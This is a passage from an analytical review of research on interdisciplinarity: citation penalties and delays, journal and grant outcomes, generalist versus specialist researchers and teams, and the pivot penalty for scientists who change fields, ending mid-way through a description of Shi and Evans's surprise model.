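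Some of the measures of interdisciplinarity were almost uncorrelated. Evenness, based on the Gini index of inequality, had a correlation of −0.09 with the Simpson index of diversity and 0.05 with the Rao-Stirling index. A paper that ranked near the top on evenness could therefore rank anywhere on the other two. When someone claims that interdisciplinary research has more impact, it matters which measure they used and whether the result held with others.

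### When there is a citation penalty

Papers have a citation penalty if they receive fewer citations than comparable papers over a stated period. Slow recognition is not necessarily a penalty, because a paper's citations can peak later than those of other papers and still be higher every year.

In *Delayed citation impact of interdisciplinary research*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied 16.5 million journal articles published between 1970 and 2007. They sorted the papers into three equal groups by interdisciplinarity (Rao-Stirling score) and plotted each group's average citations per year for the first ten years. Citations peaked after about seven years for the most interdisciplinary group, five for the middle group and three for the least interdisciplinary. The least interdisciplinary papers also received fewer citations a year than the other groups, so the raw data show that interdisciplinary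 papers reach their citation peak later but don't show an early penalty.

The gap was much smaller for individual papers. Among papers with a clear citation peak, the average time to reach it rose from 7.1 years for the least interdisciplinary 5% to 8.6 years for the most interdisciplinary 5%. Heavily cited papers affect the group averages more, and a small change in the shape of a flat-topped average curve can delay its peak by several years. The figures of seven, five and three years therefore exaggerate how much longer a typical interdisciplinary paper takes to peak.

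The delay was smaller still after adjustment for authors' records, journal, institution, field and other factors. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method with a paper that scored 0.18 on the Rao-Stirling index and peaked after two years, and another that scored 0.59 and peaked after 45. Their adjusted model implies that this difference in scores would delay the peak by only about four and a half months on average. The Rao-Stirling score by itself explained about 0.1% of the variation in papers' time to peak.

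The delay is still well supported as an average pattern. It appeared in another database, with other measures of interdisciplinarity, in prestigious journals and among well-known authors. It also appeared in comparisons of papers by the same scientist, so stable differences between scientists do not explain it. In simple comparisons within fields, the delay was about 3% in medicine, 7% in chemistry, 22% in physics and 29% in biology.

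Like papers with new journal pairs, interdisciplinary papers received fewer and later citations from their own fields. Citations from other fields also came later. The delay was shorter for papers that combined journals in more conventional ways and for those by large teams. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scientists in the home field may be biased against interdisciplinary work, but such work may also be less useful to them.

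The clearest evidence of an early penalty therefore comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared papers in the same journal and found a three-year penalty of 1% or 2% per standard deviation for variety and disparity. Over five years, Yegros-Yegros and colleagues found penalties for disparity and balance. Over 13 years, only balance had a penalty. Citations from a paper's own field can also stay low for much longer, even when its total citations are high.

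The citation penalty may depend on how common interdisciplinary work is in a field. An article in Information Matters describes evidence that interdisciplinary papers in mathematics and chemistry need a broader knowledge base to be cited as often as single-discipline papers. In psychology and biology, where interdisciplinary work is more common, interdisciplinary papers with shorter reference lists also did well.

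Citations may miss some of the value of interdisciplinary work. *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?* notes that people outside universities are more likely to help decide whether such work matters. For example, Yegros-Yegros and colleagues cite a study of Colombia by Chavarro and colleagues, in which locally relevant research tended to cite distant fields and to cite them in balanced proportions. The citation studies tend to associate both features with a disadvantage.

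### The cost in published papers

If crossing fields takes more time, a scientist may gain citations per paper but publish fewer papers. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko reported this pattern in *Prominent but Less Productive* (2017). Liu's *Interdisciplinarity and Citation Impact* lists their article among those that found higher average citations but slower recognition for interdisciplinary work.

Studies of individual papers do not capture this loss of output. Suppose one scientist stays in a single field and publishes ten papers averaging 20 citations, while another crosses fields and publishes eight averaging 25. Each has 200 citations in total. A study of papers would show a 25% advantage for crossing fields, but an employer who cared about total citations would have no reason to prefer either scientist. An employer looking for one exceptional paper would need to know how much each scientist's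 papers vary.

Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, attribute the lower output to the extra thinking and collaboration needed to integrate knowledge from different disciplines. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues give examples such as finding a shared language, agreeing on how to run the project and managing people in different places. Journal review could also slow interdisciplinary papers down.

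The cause matters because an organisation can avoid some of these disadvantages but not others. If journals cause most of the delay, researchers could avoid much of it by releasing their work without waiting for a journal. If the delay comes from learning another field's methods and vocabulary, early release would not remove it, and specialists who have to work together might face it as much as one person who covers both fields.

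### What journal reviewers accept

Citation studies usually cover only published papers, so they may overstate how successful interdisciplinary research is if journals reject interdisciplinary manuscripts more often. Xiang and colleagues also studied rejected manuscripts, using records from IOP Publishing, which mainly publishes physical science. Their data covered 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 journals between 2018 and 2022.

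The researchers measured two kinds of interdisciplinarity. A manuscript's topic is interdisciplinary if its title and abstract span several fields, and its knowledge base is interdisciplinary if its references do. For instance, a study of traffic jams that uses methods from fluid physics might have a narrow topic and a broad knowledge base. The researchers scored both kinds with the integration index, which is mathematically the same as the Rao-Stirling index. The two scores were moderately correlated (0.56).

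| One standard deviation more | Chance of acceptance | Chance that a reviewer recommends acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Interdisciplinary topic | −1.2 percentage points | −0.4 percentage points |
| Interdisciplinary knowledge base | +0.9 percentage points | +0.7 percentage points |

These estimates adjust for journal, year, manuscript type, number of references, team size and the authors' earlier publications and citations. The journals in the sample accepted a little over half of manuscripts, so a difference of about one percentage point is small. Xiang and colleagues conclude that researchers should not avoid interdisciplinary work for fear of rejection by journals. The small difference also suggests that selection by journals like these would not greatly distort citation studies.

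They suggest that a broad topic makes a paper's crossing of categories obvious, and reviewers may not know which field's standards to apply. A broad reference list could instead show that the authors have drawn on more information. In *Does interdisciplinarity pay off?* (Hindi, 2025), an article about the study, Teplitskiy also says that it is difficult to please several audiences. But references are easier to change than a topic, and authors can add some to show reviewers that they know the relevant literature. More careful authors may also read more widely. The study does not show that adding references from another field would raise a manuscript's chances.

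The penalty for a broad topic was smaller when the references were also broad. The model's coefficients imply that the penalty falls by about 44% when the references are one standard deviation broader than average, and reaches zero only at about 2.3 standard deviations. Hindi's article says that the penalty disappears when the references are broad, but few manuscripts have references broad enough for that.

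Results also differed by type of journal. At journals that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary or listed under several subjects, both kinds of breadth were associated with better outcomes. At single-subject journals, a broad topic was associated with worse outcomes, while a broad knowledge base was associated with better reviews but a lower chance of acceptance. The researchers advise authors submitting to single-subject journals to keep to one field's topic but cite widely, though their acceptance results don't support citing widely.

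The difference between journals suggests that much of the penalty depends on who evaluates the manuscripts. If interdisciplinary manuscripts were simply worse, interdisciplinary journals would probably mark them down too. But authors choose where to submit, so the two types of journal may have received different manuscripts.

The sample also covers only 57% of the 224,259 manuscripts in the publisher's records, because the researchers needed each manuscript's abstract and references, which they took from the OpenAlex database. Rejected manuscripts that never appeared anywhere else would usually be missing. If those manuscripts often had broad topics, the true penalty is larger than the estimate. Few submissions combined distant fields such as physics and social science, so the results may not apply to papers that combine fields such as machine learning and political philosophy.

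### Grants and careers

Grant applicants also seem to face a penalty for interdisciplinary work. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua reported this in a 2016 *Nature* paper titled *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*. According to Xiang and colleagues, Seeber and colleagues found that the penalty was weaker where panels were not organised by discipline. Bromham's and Seeber's teams both measured interdisciplinarity by the fields that applicants declared. Declared fields are closer to a paper's topic than to its reference list, so these results are consistent with the penalty for broad topics at journals.

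Interdisciplinary proposals may be funded less often because they are weaker or more likely to fail, so their lower success rate, like that of novel proposals, does not prove that reviewers were unfair. The penalty is smaller without disciplinary panels, which suggests that the way funders organise review contributes to it. However, different panels may also receive different proposals, which could affect these comparisons because reviewers were not assigned at random, as they were in the Boudreau experiment.

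Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Sun, Livan, Ma and Latora, which found that researchers doing highly interdisciplinary work often had better funding performance in the long run. This is compatible with a lower chance of success per application, since a researcher can still raise more money by applying more often or winning larger grants. Long-run comparisons can also overstate the success of interdisciplinary researchers if weak early results push some of them out of academia and only those who remain are counted.

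The evidence on careers is also mixed. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that interdisciplinary researchers advanced more slowly in their careers. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues summarise interviews by Bruce and colleagues, in which people in interdisciplinary collaborations reported poor career structures, low esteem from colleagues and difficulty publishing in leading journals. Interviews can show which obstacles researchers encounter, but not how common they are or whether specialists report similar ones.

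Wang and colleagues mention a study by Millar, who found that doctoral graduates with interdisciplinary dissertations had better career placements and published more. This does not necessarily contradict the lower output that Leahey and colleagues reported, because someone can write an interdisciplinary dissertation and then specialise. Students with strong supervisors may also be more likely to attempt such a dissertation.

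One explanation for career penalties is that universities hire mainly through disciplines. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues describe Turner's argument that departments award PhDs, teach undergraduates and hold professional meetings within a discipline, and so keep producing people and jobs that fit each other. A good researcher who fits no department could struggle to find a post, so an employer outside this system should be cautious about treating a modest academic career as evidence of weak research. It isn't evidence of hidden talent either, because most reasons careers stall have nothing to do with crossing disciplines.

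### Novelty and disruption

Interdisciplinary papers tend to score higher for novelty, but this may be due more to how novelty is scored than to the papers themselves. Xiang and colleagues note that Fontana and colleagues found a correlation of 0.887 between the atypicality score of Uzzi and colleagues and a common measure of interdisciplinarity. Using this score to test whether interdisciplinary papers are more novel therefore comes close to measuring the same thing twice. A better test would use a different kind of evidence, such as new phrases in the text or experts' opinions.

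The disruption index raises a different problem because an interdisciplinary paper may score near zero merely for citing popular sources in two fields. But its score rises if readers in a third field cite it without citing its sources. The paper on auction theory and bees could therefore score higher or lower than an equally original specialist paper. To learn whether crossing fields makes research more disruptive, researchers would at least need to compare papers with similar numbers of references and equally popular sources.

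A highly cited paper isn't necessarily a breakthrough. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues describe a survey by Ioannidis and colleagues in which biomedical scientists associated their most cited papers more with continuous progress and synthesis than with disruptive innovation or surprise. Interdisciplinary papers may therefore gain citations because they bring existing knowledge together for a wider audience. That can be valuable, but it may not be what an organisation seeking breakthroughs wants.

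## Breadth in one person or across a team

A project that needs knowledge from several fields can get it from one person who has worked in all of them or from a team of specialists. Studies of papers usually can't distinguish these cases, because both can produce the same reference list. Studies of inventors, comic-book creators, mathematicians and scientists have compared generalists and specialists more directly. Much of this work favours generalists, but the study with the strongest design found that specialists outperformed them when the specialists' field began to advance faster.

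### The burden of knowledge

*The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2008) gives the best-known explanation of why researchers specialise and work in teams. Jones starts from the fact that people can inherit a machine but not an education. Everyone is born knowing almost nothing and learns at a limited rate, so as knowledge accumulates, researchers need longer to learn enough to build on earlier work.

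Researchers can respond by training for longer, which leaves them less time for research, or by learning a narrower area. Researchers who specialize this way can carry out fewer ideas alone, so they need teams. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the initial idea and worked on it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

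Jones looked for these responses in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The patents do not give inventors' ages, so he matched names and postcodes with a public website of birth dates and found ages for about 56,000 inventors. He measured specialisation by how often inventors switched technological fields between one patent and the next. This measure included only people who invented alone, since a specialist can appear on patents in many fields by joining different teams.

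| Outcome | Change over time | Differences between fields |
|---|---|---|
| Team size | Rose from 1.73 inventors to 2.33 | From 1.41 for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs |
| Switching between fields | Fell by about 6% per decade | Less common where patents build on more earlier work |
| Age at first patent | Rose by 0.66 years per decade | About 29 in 31 of 36 categories |

Jones measured how much knowledge lies behind a patent by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them came from larger teams, but their inventors were hardly any older when they started. That is surprising, because one would expect people in demanding fields to train longer.

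Jones explains this with a model in which people choose their field partly for the income. They move between fields until expected incomes are equal, and after that nobody has a reason to accept much more training in one field than in another. The cost of an education in the model is

cost = (breadth × depth)^ε

where breadth is the share of a field's underlying knowledge that a person learns, depth is how much there is to know, and ε is a positive number. If one field is twice as deep as another and people train equally long in both, those in the deeper field can learn only half as large a share of it. They therefore specialise more. Over time, training does get longer, because a growing market makes inventions more valuable and education more worthwhile, but people still become narrower.

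The patent trends fit this account but don't prove it. Cheaper communication or more complex products could also have made teams larger. The age data come from an unrepresentative subset of inventors. The trend in specialisation is based on inventors working alone, who may have become a more unusual group as teamwork spread.

Even if Jones is right, his argument does not imply that a team of specialists does better work than a generalist. In his model, people with broader knowledge have more ideas. People specialize because broad knowledge takes too much effort to acquire, so someone who has it could be especially valuable.

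### Comic-book creators and inventors

Taylor and Greve (2006), in *Superman or the Fantastic Four?*, compared individuals with teams in the comic-book industry. They expected experience in several areas to produce more unusual combinations, and therefore more extreme successes and failures, and long experience to raise the average. Teams' comics varied more in value than individuals' comics, but individuals were better at combining diverse knowledge.

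Whether individuals did better than teams depended on how many genres they had worked in. According to Big Think's *Lateral thinking*, a creator who had worked in two genres did worse than a team of three who had each worked in one, but a creator who had worked in more than four did better than a team with the same range of experience.

This threshold may not apply to research. A comic-book writer can presumably learn a new genre much faster than a chemist can learn neuroscience, so the burden of knowledge is lighter in comics. Publishers may also offer new genres to creators who have already done well, in which case experience in five genres is partly a sign of talent.

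Inventors are a closer comparison. *The Renaissance of the Renaissance Man?*, a 2012 working paper by Melero and Palomeras, studied 39,894 teams at 1,987 firms that patented in the US electrical and electronics industry between 1985 and 1999. It measured a team's variety by the number of technological areas in which at least one member had already patented, and its members' breadth by the average number of areas per person. For example, a team of three that covers three areas has a variety of 3. Its average breadth is 1 if each member has patented in a different area, and 3 if every member has patented in all three.

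Melero and Palomeras found that teams received more citations to their patents when their members had individually patented in more areas. An average of one more area per member went with 2.36% more citations when the researchers defined areas by 416 narrow patent classes, and 3.66% more when they used 36 wider categories. These estimates compare teams within the same firm and adjust for team size and for the number and citations of members' earlier patents. Once the researchers accounted for members' individual breadth, the variety of the team as a whole had no significant effect.

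These effects are small for an employer choosing one person. If a team of four replaced a member with someone who had patented in one more class, and a colleague already covered that class, the team's average breadth would rise by 0.25. The estimates imply that this would bring about 0.6% more citations.

The two kinds of breadth are also hard to separate in these data because their correlation was almost 0.9. In addition, an inventor's earlier patents may have been team efforts. An expert in circuit testing who had joined five varied projects would count as a generalist, even if she did the same job on all of them. Three specialists who had invented together before would each get credit for every area their joint patents covered. High average breadth may therefore partly reflect teammates who already knew how to work together. The researchers adjusted for members' time at the firm and number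 of past co-inventors, but not for whether the team had worked together before.

Melero and Palomeras tested whether generalists help by making inventions more original, which they measured by how widely a patent's citations spread across classes. Originality accounted for only about 10% of the effect. They attribute more of the benefit to better communication, less conflict and less free riding, where members make less effort because colleagues can't judge it, but they didn't measure any of these. The remaining 90% is whatever their measure of originality didn't explain, which could include differences in ability that earlier citations don't capture.

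In the published version of *The Renaissance Man is not dead!*, Melero and Palomeras (2015) are more cautious. They say that generalists are especially valuable in uncertain contexts and that a lack of specialised contributions could also hold a team back.

### Mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

*Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, 2019) proposes that the pace of a field determines whether specialists or generalists do better. In a slow-moving field, specialists gradually exhaust the promising combinations of what they know, while generalists can bring in ideas from elsewhere. When a field speeds up, it keeps producing new results. Specialists can absorb these faster and see which gaps they fill, while generalists have to keep up with several fields at once.

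Specialists may also get stuck in familiar methods. In a 1942 experiment, Abraham Luchins gave people a series of water-jug puzzles that all had the same solution. He then gave them puzzles that had a much simpler one. Nobody in the group that got no warning found it, but over 60% did in a group he had warned to be careful.

Teodoridis and colleagues used the opening of Soviet mathematics after 1989 as a natural experiment, because simply comparing fast and slow fields would not test the idea, since successful researchers also make their field move faster. The Soviet Union had some of the world's best mathematicians but restricted their travel and kept them from publishing abroad. When those restrictions ended, a large stock of unfamiliar results reached the rest of the world. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when a colleague from the Soviet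 Union told him that scientists there had done a lot of work on such problems.

Soviet mathematicians had advanced some subfields much further than others, so the opening changed those subfields more. The researchers counted mathematicians as working in fast-moving areas if they were in the top 10% for how much of their earlier work lay in subfields with strong Soviet contributions. They followed the output from 1980 to 2000 of 6,358 non-Soviet mathematicians with at least four papers from the 1980s, and excluded papers with Soviet co-authors.

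They measured breadth from each person's papers before the collapse, using 33 subfields:

diversification = 1 − √(sum of the squared shares of papers in each subfield)

Someone who published in only one subfield scores 0 and counts as a specialist. Someone who divided their papers equally between two subfields scores 0.29, just enough to count as a generalist. The researchers left out everyone in between. The broadest person in the sample scored 0.531, about the same as someone who divided their papers equally among four or five subfields. Everyone in the sample was a pure mathematician, so a generalist here is much narrower than someone who combines, say, mathematics and philosophy.

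The table shows how output changed after the collapse, compared with each person's own earlier output. Each paper counts as 1 plus its later citations. The figures are calculated from the study's estimates and scaled so that the change for generalists in slow-moving areas equals 100.

| | Slow-moving areas | Fast-moving areas |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 100 | 63 |
| Specialists | 78 | 90 |

Relative to their own earlier records, specialists did about 22% worse than generalists in slow-moving areas and 43% better in fast-moving ones. Teodoridis and colleagues report a larger figure for fast-moving areas, 83%, because theirs also includes the gap by which specialists trailed in slow-moving areas. For simple counts of papers, the same calculation gives 8% worse in slow-moving areas and 26% better in fast-moving ones. Results for papers in the top 5% by citations followed the same pattern.

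Generalists started with better records and were about 1.6 times as likely as specialists to have produced highly cited papers. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with 2,038 specialists and 2,038 generalists who had matching earlier records, and found slightly larger effects.

Specialists and generalists showed no sign of diverging in this way before 1989, which supports the claim that the Soviet results caused the change. The pattern also held in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that Soviet mathematicians who moved abroad caused the change by competing for jobs.

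### Why generalists lost ground

The output of generalists in fast-moving areas fell by 37% compared with that of generalists in slow-moving areas. Teodoridis and colleagues attribute this partly to competition for collaborators and attention. After adjusting for earlier differences, generalists in fast-moving areas had about 33% fewer distinct collaborators than those in slow-moving areas, while specialists had 7% more. Specialists in fast-moving areas worked more with one another and less with generalists, while the reverse was true in slow-moving areas.

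The reason for the decline matters to employers. If generalists did worse because they could not find collaborators, an organisation could prevent this by assigning them colleagues. If they did worse because they could not keep up with several literatures, assigning them colleagues would help less. The collaboration data cannot be used to separate these explanations, since mathematicians may have avoided generalists because they had fallen behind.

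Specialists and generalists also differed in their exposure to the Soviet results. A specialist in the most affected subfield did all their work there, while a generalist might have done only half of theirs in it. Lower exposure could explain why generalists benefited less, but not why their output fell. The main results also held with continuous measures of breadth and exposure instead of cut-offs.

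A bigger limit is that the study examined only one kind of change, in which a large stock of results arrived from people working in the same subfields, using ideas that specialists were well prepared to understand. It does not cover fields that speed up because of a new tool or ideas from another discipline. Specialists might then have to abandon the methods they know best, and generalists might adapt faster.

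It also compares individuals with individuals, so we can't infer from it that several specialists would outperform one generalist on a joint project, or that a team in a fast-moving field needs no generalists. But the event changed the field's pace from outside, so the study is much better evidence about cause and effect than the studies of comics and patents.

### Depth for new topics, breadth for citations

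Whether depth or breadth is better may also depend on what counts as success. Kaplan and Vakili (2015), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation*, studied patents on buckminsterfullerenes and carbon nanotubes (tiny cages and tubes of carbon atoms) to separate the novelty of an idea from its economic value. Earlier studies had mostly counted citations, which are a rough guide to economic value but may be a poor measure of novelty.

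To find new ideas, they used topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together and treats each document as a mixture of the resulting topics. A patent counted as a breakthrough in novelty if it originated a new topic. They used the number of citations from later patents as a measure of economic value.

Patents that started new topics tended to combine closely related knowledge. Patents that combined distant or diverse knowledge were less likely to start new topics but received more citations. Patents that started new topics also tended to receive more citations, so combining closely related knowledge was indirectly linked to economic value. Fewer than 1% of patents were breakthroughs in both starting new topics and citations, but these appeared to have the greatest effect on later inventions.

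This goes against the common view that distant combinations produce new ideas, which then attract citations. Kaplan and Vakili suggest that inventors need to know an area well before they can see which of its assumptions are wrong. Broad patents may get more citations partly because they interest people in several areas, and because inventors and patent examiners are more likely to come across them.

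The measure of novelty depends on which documents the researchers compare. If an inventor brought a familiar idea into nanotube research from another field, its vocabulary could look new among nanotube patents. That error would favour broad combinations, so it can't easily explain why local search did better.

The study is about patents in one area of nanotechnology, not about people, so it doesn't show that specialists start new topics and generalists get cited. It does show that an organisation could reach opposite conclusions about breadth depending on how it measures success.

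### Broad people and broad papers

Two preprints by the same four researchers come closest to separating the breadth of a team's members from the breadth of its work. In *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, Risha, Lin and colleagues (2023) assigned papers to 292 fields and classified scientists as specialists if at least half of their first-authored papers were in one field, and as generalists otherwise. They then compared interdisciplinary teams of only generalists with those of only specialists, leaving out mixed teams.

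Teams of generalists had 31% higher odds than teams of specialists of writing a paper in the top 5% by disruption, after adjustment for team size, publication year and average career age. If teams of specialists had a 5% chance, teams of generalists would have about a 6.4% chance. When the researchers used 19 broad disciplines instead of 292 fields, the odds for teams of generalists were 84% higher than for teams of specialists. Teams of generalists also cited more unusual combinations of journals as the number of fields grew.

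It is less clear whether generalist teams can combine more fields without becoming less disruptive, because versions of the preprint differ. In one version, specialists' chance of writing a highly disruptive paper fell from 5.5% to 4.3% as the number of fields rose from three to ten, while generalists' chance stayed the same. In another version, based on a different sample, Risha and colleagues report that both kinds of team became less disruptive as they covered more fields. Generalists remained ahead in both versions.

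Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, improved the measure of individual breadth. People who publish more papers tend to cover more fields, so simple counts make long careers look broad. The researchers instead estimated how quickly each scientist entered new fields:

F ∝ N^β

where N is the number of papers a scientist has written, F is the number of fields they cover, and β is higher for generalists. Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, had a β of 0.72. Each time his number of papers doubled, his number of fields grew by about 65%. For Giovanni Abbiendi, a physicist with a β of 0.23, it grew by about 17%.

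Lin and colleagues called scientists generalists if their β was above the median. Papers that cited more fields were less likely to be highly disruptive. But for every number of fields cited, papers by all-generalist teams were more likely to be highly disruptive than papers by mixed or all-specialist teams. This suggests that generalists don't succeed simply by drawing on more fields in each paper.

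The researchers' explanation is that moving between fields keeps scientists from becoming attached to the ideas they learned early on. As evidence, they found that the reference a scientist cited most often over a career tended to come from later in that career for generalists than for specialists. That fits the explanation, but scientists who change fields need new references whether or not they think more freely.

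Both preprints depend on the disruption index, so the length and completeness of reference lists could affect their results. Generalists have become rarer since the early twentieth century, when reference lists were shorter and records were worse. The 2023 regression adjusts for publication year but not for the number of references. The main comparison in the 2026 preprint matches papers only by the number of fields they cite. Some of the apparent advantage of generalists could therefore come from when they published and how many sources they cited.

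Another problem is that Lin and colleagues calculated β from a scientist's whole career, including papers written after a breakthrough. Success could therefore lead to breadth, because a famous scientist may find it easier to get funding and collaborators in a new field. Neither preprint tests whether breadth at the time of hiring predicts later success, which is what an employer needs to know.

Generalists also published fewer papers a year than specialists, so their higher rate of disruptive work per paper does not necessarily mean more breakthroughs per person.

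### Newly formed teams

A team's history may matter as well as its members' breadth. In *Fresh teams are associated with original and multidisciplinary research*, Zeng and colleagues (2021) measured how many members of a paper's team had not worked together before. Papers by fresher teams tended to score higher on disruption and to influence a wider range of disciplines, especially when the teams were large. Bringing in new people mattered more than forming new links between existing members.

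This association does not show that breaking up a team would make its work more original. A group may recruit new colleagues when it starts a new line of research and keep the same people when it continues an old project. The choice of project would then explain both the new members and the originality. A continuing group is also likely to cite its own earlier papers, and the new paper's disruption score falls when later researchers cite it together with those papers.

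Taylor and Greve found that comics varied more in value when their creators had experience of working together, which also complicates the idea that familiarity makes teams conventional. People who know each other well may be more willing to try something risky, or better able to carry it out. The outcomes in the two studies are so different that neither refutes the other, but together they give little reason to prefer new teams in general.

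### When to put the breadth in one person

The evidence on pace, which comes mainly from mathematics, supports choosing specialists when new results are arriving quickly in their own area and generalists when progress there has slowed. New tools may call for a mixture. *Stop underestimating the role of generalists in innovation* (Fortune, 2021), an opinion piece by a professor at the USC Marshall School of Business, describes research in which new technology led to the most knowledge production, on the widest range of topics, in teams with both generalists and specialists. It summarizes this research only briefly, so it deserves less weight than the study of mathematicians.

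How easily people can divide the task may also matter. Melero and Palomeras suggest that specialists may do better when members apply their expertise separately or combine it in a standard way, as an airline's cabin crew does. A generalist should be more useful when the hard part is working out how the pieces fit together. Melero and Palomeras cite research by Rulke and Galaskiewicz in which teams of business students ran simulated companies. Teams whose members each had experience in several business functions did better than teams of specialists. In venture capital, by contrast, Gompers and colleagues found that firms investing in many industries did better when their individual investors were highly specialised. One possible reason is that a specialist can assess a single investment largely alone, whereas a company's pricing, production and marketing decisions affect one another. None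 of these researchers measured how easily the work could be divided, so its influence is plausible but largely untested.

Putting the breadth in one person makes coordination easier, because specialists have to explain their ideas across different vocabularies and may not be able to judge each other's work. Melero and Palomeras think that a single generalist might be enough to connect a team of specialists, though they did not test this. Lin and colleagues found that all-generalist teams were more disruptive than mixed ones, which gives some reason to doubt that one generalist is enough, but they did not separate mixed teams with one generalist from those with several.

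An employer has to weigh these savings against the drawbacks of hiring for breadth. Melero and Palomeras suggest that generalists may produce more valuable inventions and still be uneconomic, because broad knowledge is so expensive to acquire. This would reconcile their results with Jones's argument. But an employer who hires an established generalist doesn't pay directly for the years of learning. The employer may instead have to pay a higher salary and accept less depth than a specialist would have. The missing depth matters most if nobody else on the team can supply it.

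## Researchers who move in from another field

A researcher can bring knowledge into a new field without having broad experience. A physicist who writes her first paper on proteins after twenty years of work on superconductors is a specialist from outside the paper's field. A generalist who already works in both fields could write the same paper without moving. We therefore can't use evidence about generalists to judge how well researchers do when they move into a new field.

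Two large studies of researchers who change fields seem to contradict each other. In one, papers do worse the further their authors move from their earlier work. In the other, papers by authors from distant fields are several times as likely as others to become hits.

### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured how far each paper departs from its author's recent work. They counted how often the author's papers from the previous three years cited each journal, did the same for the new paper, and compared the two:

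pivot size = 1 − cosine similarity of the two sets of counts

The pivot size is 0 if the researcher cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if the old and new references have no journals in common. Suppose a researcher's recent papers cite journal A 60 times and journal B 40 times, and the new paper cites A 6 times and a new journal, C, 14 times. The cosine similarity is 0.33, so the pivot size is 0.67.

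The study covers 37 million papers from 1970 to 2020 and 1.8 million US patents from 1980 to 2015. A hit is a paper in the top 5% by citations for its field and year, or a patent in the top 5% for its technology class and year. The hit rate fell steeply as pivots grew, for both papers and patents.

The penalty does not depend on using journals to measure distance. When Hill and colleagues used 154 broad fields instead of about 40,000 journals, most pivots looked smaller, but the penalty remained. It also remained for patents at every level of their classification, from 9 broad sections to more than 210,000 narrow subgroups.

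The database could create false pivots by treating two people with the same name as one person who had changed field. To check for this, the researchers randomly picked ten authors with pivot scores above 0.95 in 2020 and compared 158 of their papers with CVs and online profiles. They confirmed the authorship of the large majority, including all ten of the extreme pivots.

The penalty may also arise because weaker researchers move more often, perhaps because their work in their first field is going badly. Hill and colleagues also compared papers within individual careers, using smoother citation measures because many researchers never write a hit. The penalty persisted, so stable differences between people don't explain it. But this comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that researchers move at bad moments, such as after losing a grant.

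To deal with this, the researchers looked at events that individual scientists did not choose. A retraction gives scientists working in the same area a reason to leave it, so the researchers used 13,455 retracted papers as a natural experiment, comparing affected scientists with a control group. COVID-19 instead drew scientists towards a new topic, and the researchers identified about 95,500 papers on it from 2020 alone. In both cases, larger pivots were associated with lower impact. Scientists still decided whether to respond and how far to move, so this evidence is weaker than a randomized experiment would provide, but it is much better than a simple comparison of movers and stayers.

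The study doesn't establish how long the penalty lasts. If the physicist spends three years publishing only on proteins, her next protein paper will count as a small pivot, because the main comparison goes back only three years. The main result is therefore about the first papers after a move. The penalty also appeared when the researchers compared each paper with the author's entire earlier career, which makes a mover's papers look distant for longer. That hints that the penalty lasts, but the result is an average over movers' first papers and their later ones.

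The study also gives every co-author full credit for a paper. A statistician who runs the analysis for a team of cancer researchers can have a very large pivot score, even though the team has plenty of cancer expertise. The study includes only people with at least five works, so it provides little evidence about newcomers to research.

An anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the study praised its data but thought it had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough (*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, 2025). The reviewer also suggested that pivots might be rewarded later. This concern is reasonable, because papers with new journal pairs and interdisciplinary papers are slow to gain recognition. Comparing papers from the same field and year doesn't correct for such a delay.

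### Changing fields before a PhD

Established researchers who move leave behind expertise, a reputation and a network of colleagues, and Hill and colleagues found some evidence that this causes the penalty. People who change fields at the start of their careers have less to leave behind, so their penalty might be smaller. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) tested this using all 171,347 PhD applications to a large US public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's last degree was in a different subject from the programme.

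Applicants who changed subject were slightly less likely to be admitted. After adjustment for grades, test scores, earlier university and other factors, an average-sized change of subject was associated with a fall of 0.80 percentage points in the chance of admission, against a baseline of 15%. A drop of 0.06 points in undergraduate grade average had about the same effect.

Among those who enrolled, an average pivot was associated with a 10.7% lower rate of graduation at any given time, meaning that movers took longer to finish or were less likely to do so. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. Movers published about as much as other students and were cited about as often. They were no more likely to be in the top fifth of their cohort on either measure, apart from one marginal result for publications that did not hold up with better measures of distance.

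These results don't fit well with the idea that changing fields is risky but has a high potential reward. But reaching the top fifth of a PhD cohort is a much lower bar than making a breakthrough, and early publications may come too soon to show who will make one. The comparison after enrolment also includes only applicants whom the university admitted. If admissions committees held movers to a higher standard, those admitted may have been unusually strong, and the true disadvantage of moving would be larger than the comparison suggests.

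### Surprising papers and distant authors

*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) provides the more optimistic evidence. Shi and Evans built a model that predicts which combinations of knowledge will appear in the following year's papers, and scored a paper as surprising if the model gave its combination a low probability. They applied it to 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents.

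The model gives each paper a content score and a context score. The content score is based on the keywords that describe the paper's subject, and the context score is based on the journals and conferences it cites, which show where it draws its knowledge from. Each score considers all of the paper's keywords or cited journals together, unlike the scores based on pairs of journals.

It places each keyword or journal on a map with many dimensions, which roughly correspond to scientific fields. Each item i has a share θ in each dimension d, and its shares add up to 1. It also has a salience r, which reflects how popular it is. The expected frequency of a combination is

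λ = (sum over d of the product of θ for all items) × (product of r for all items)

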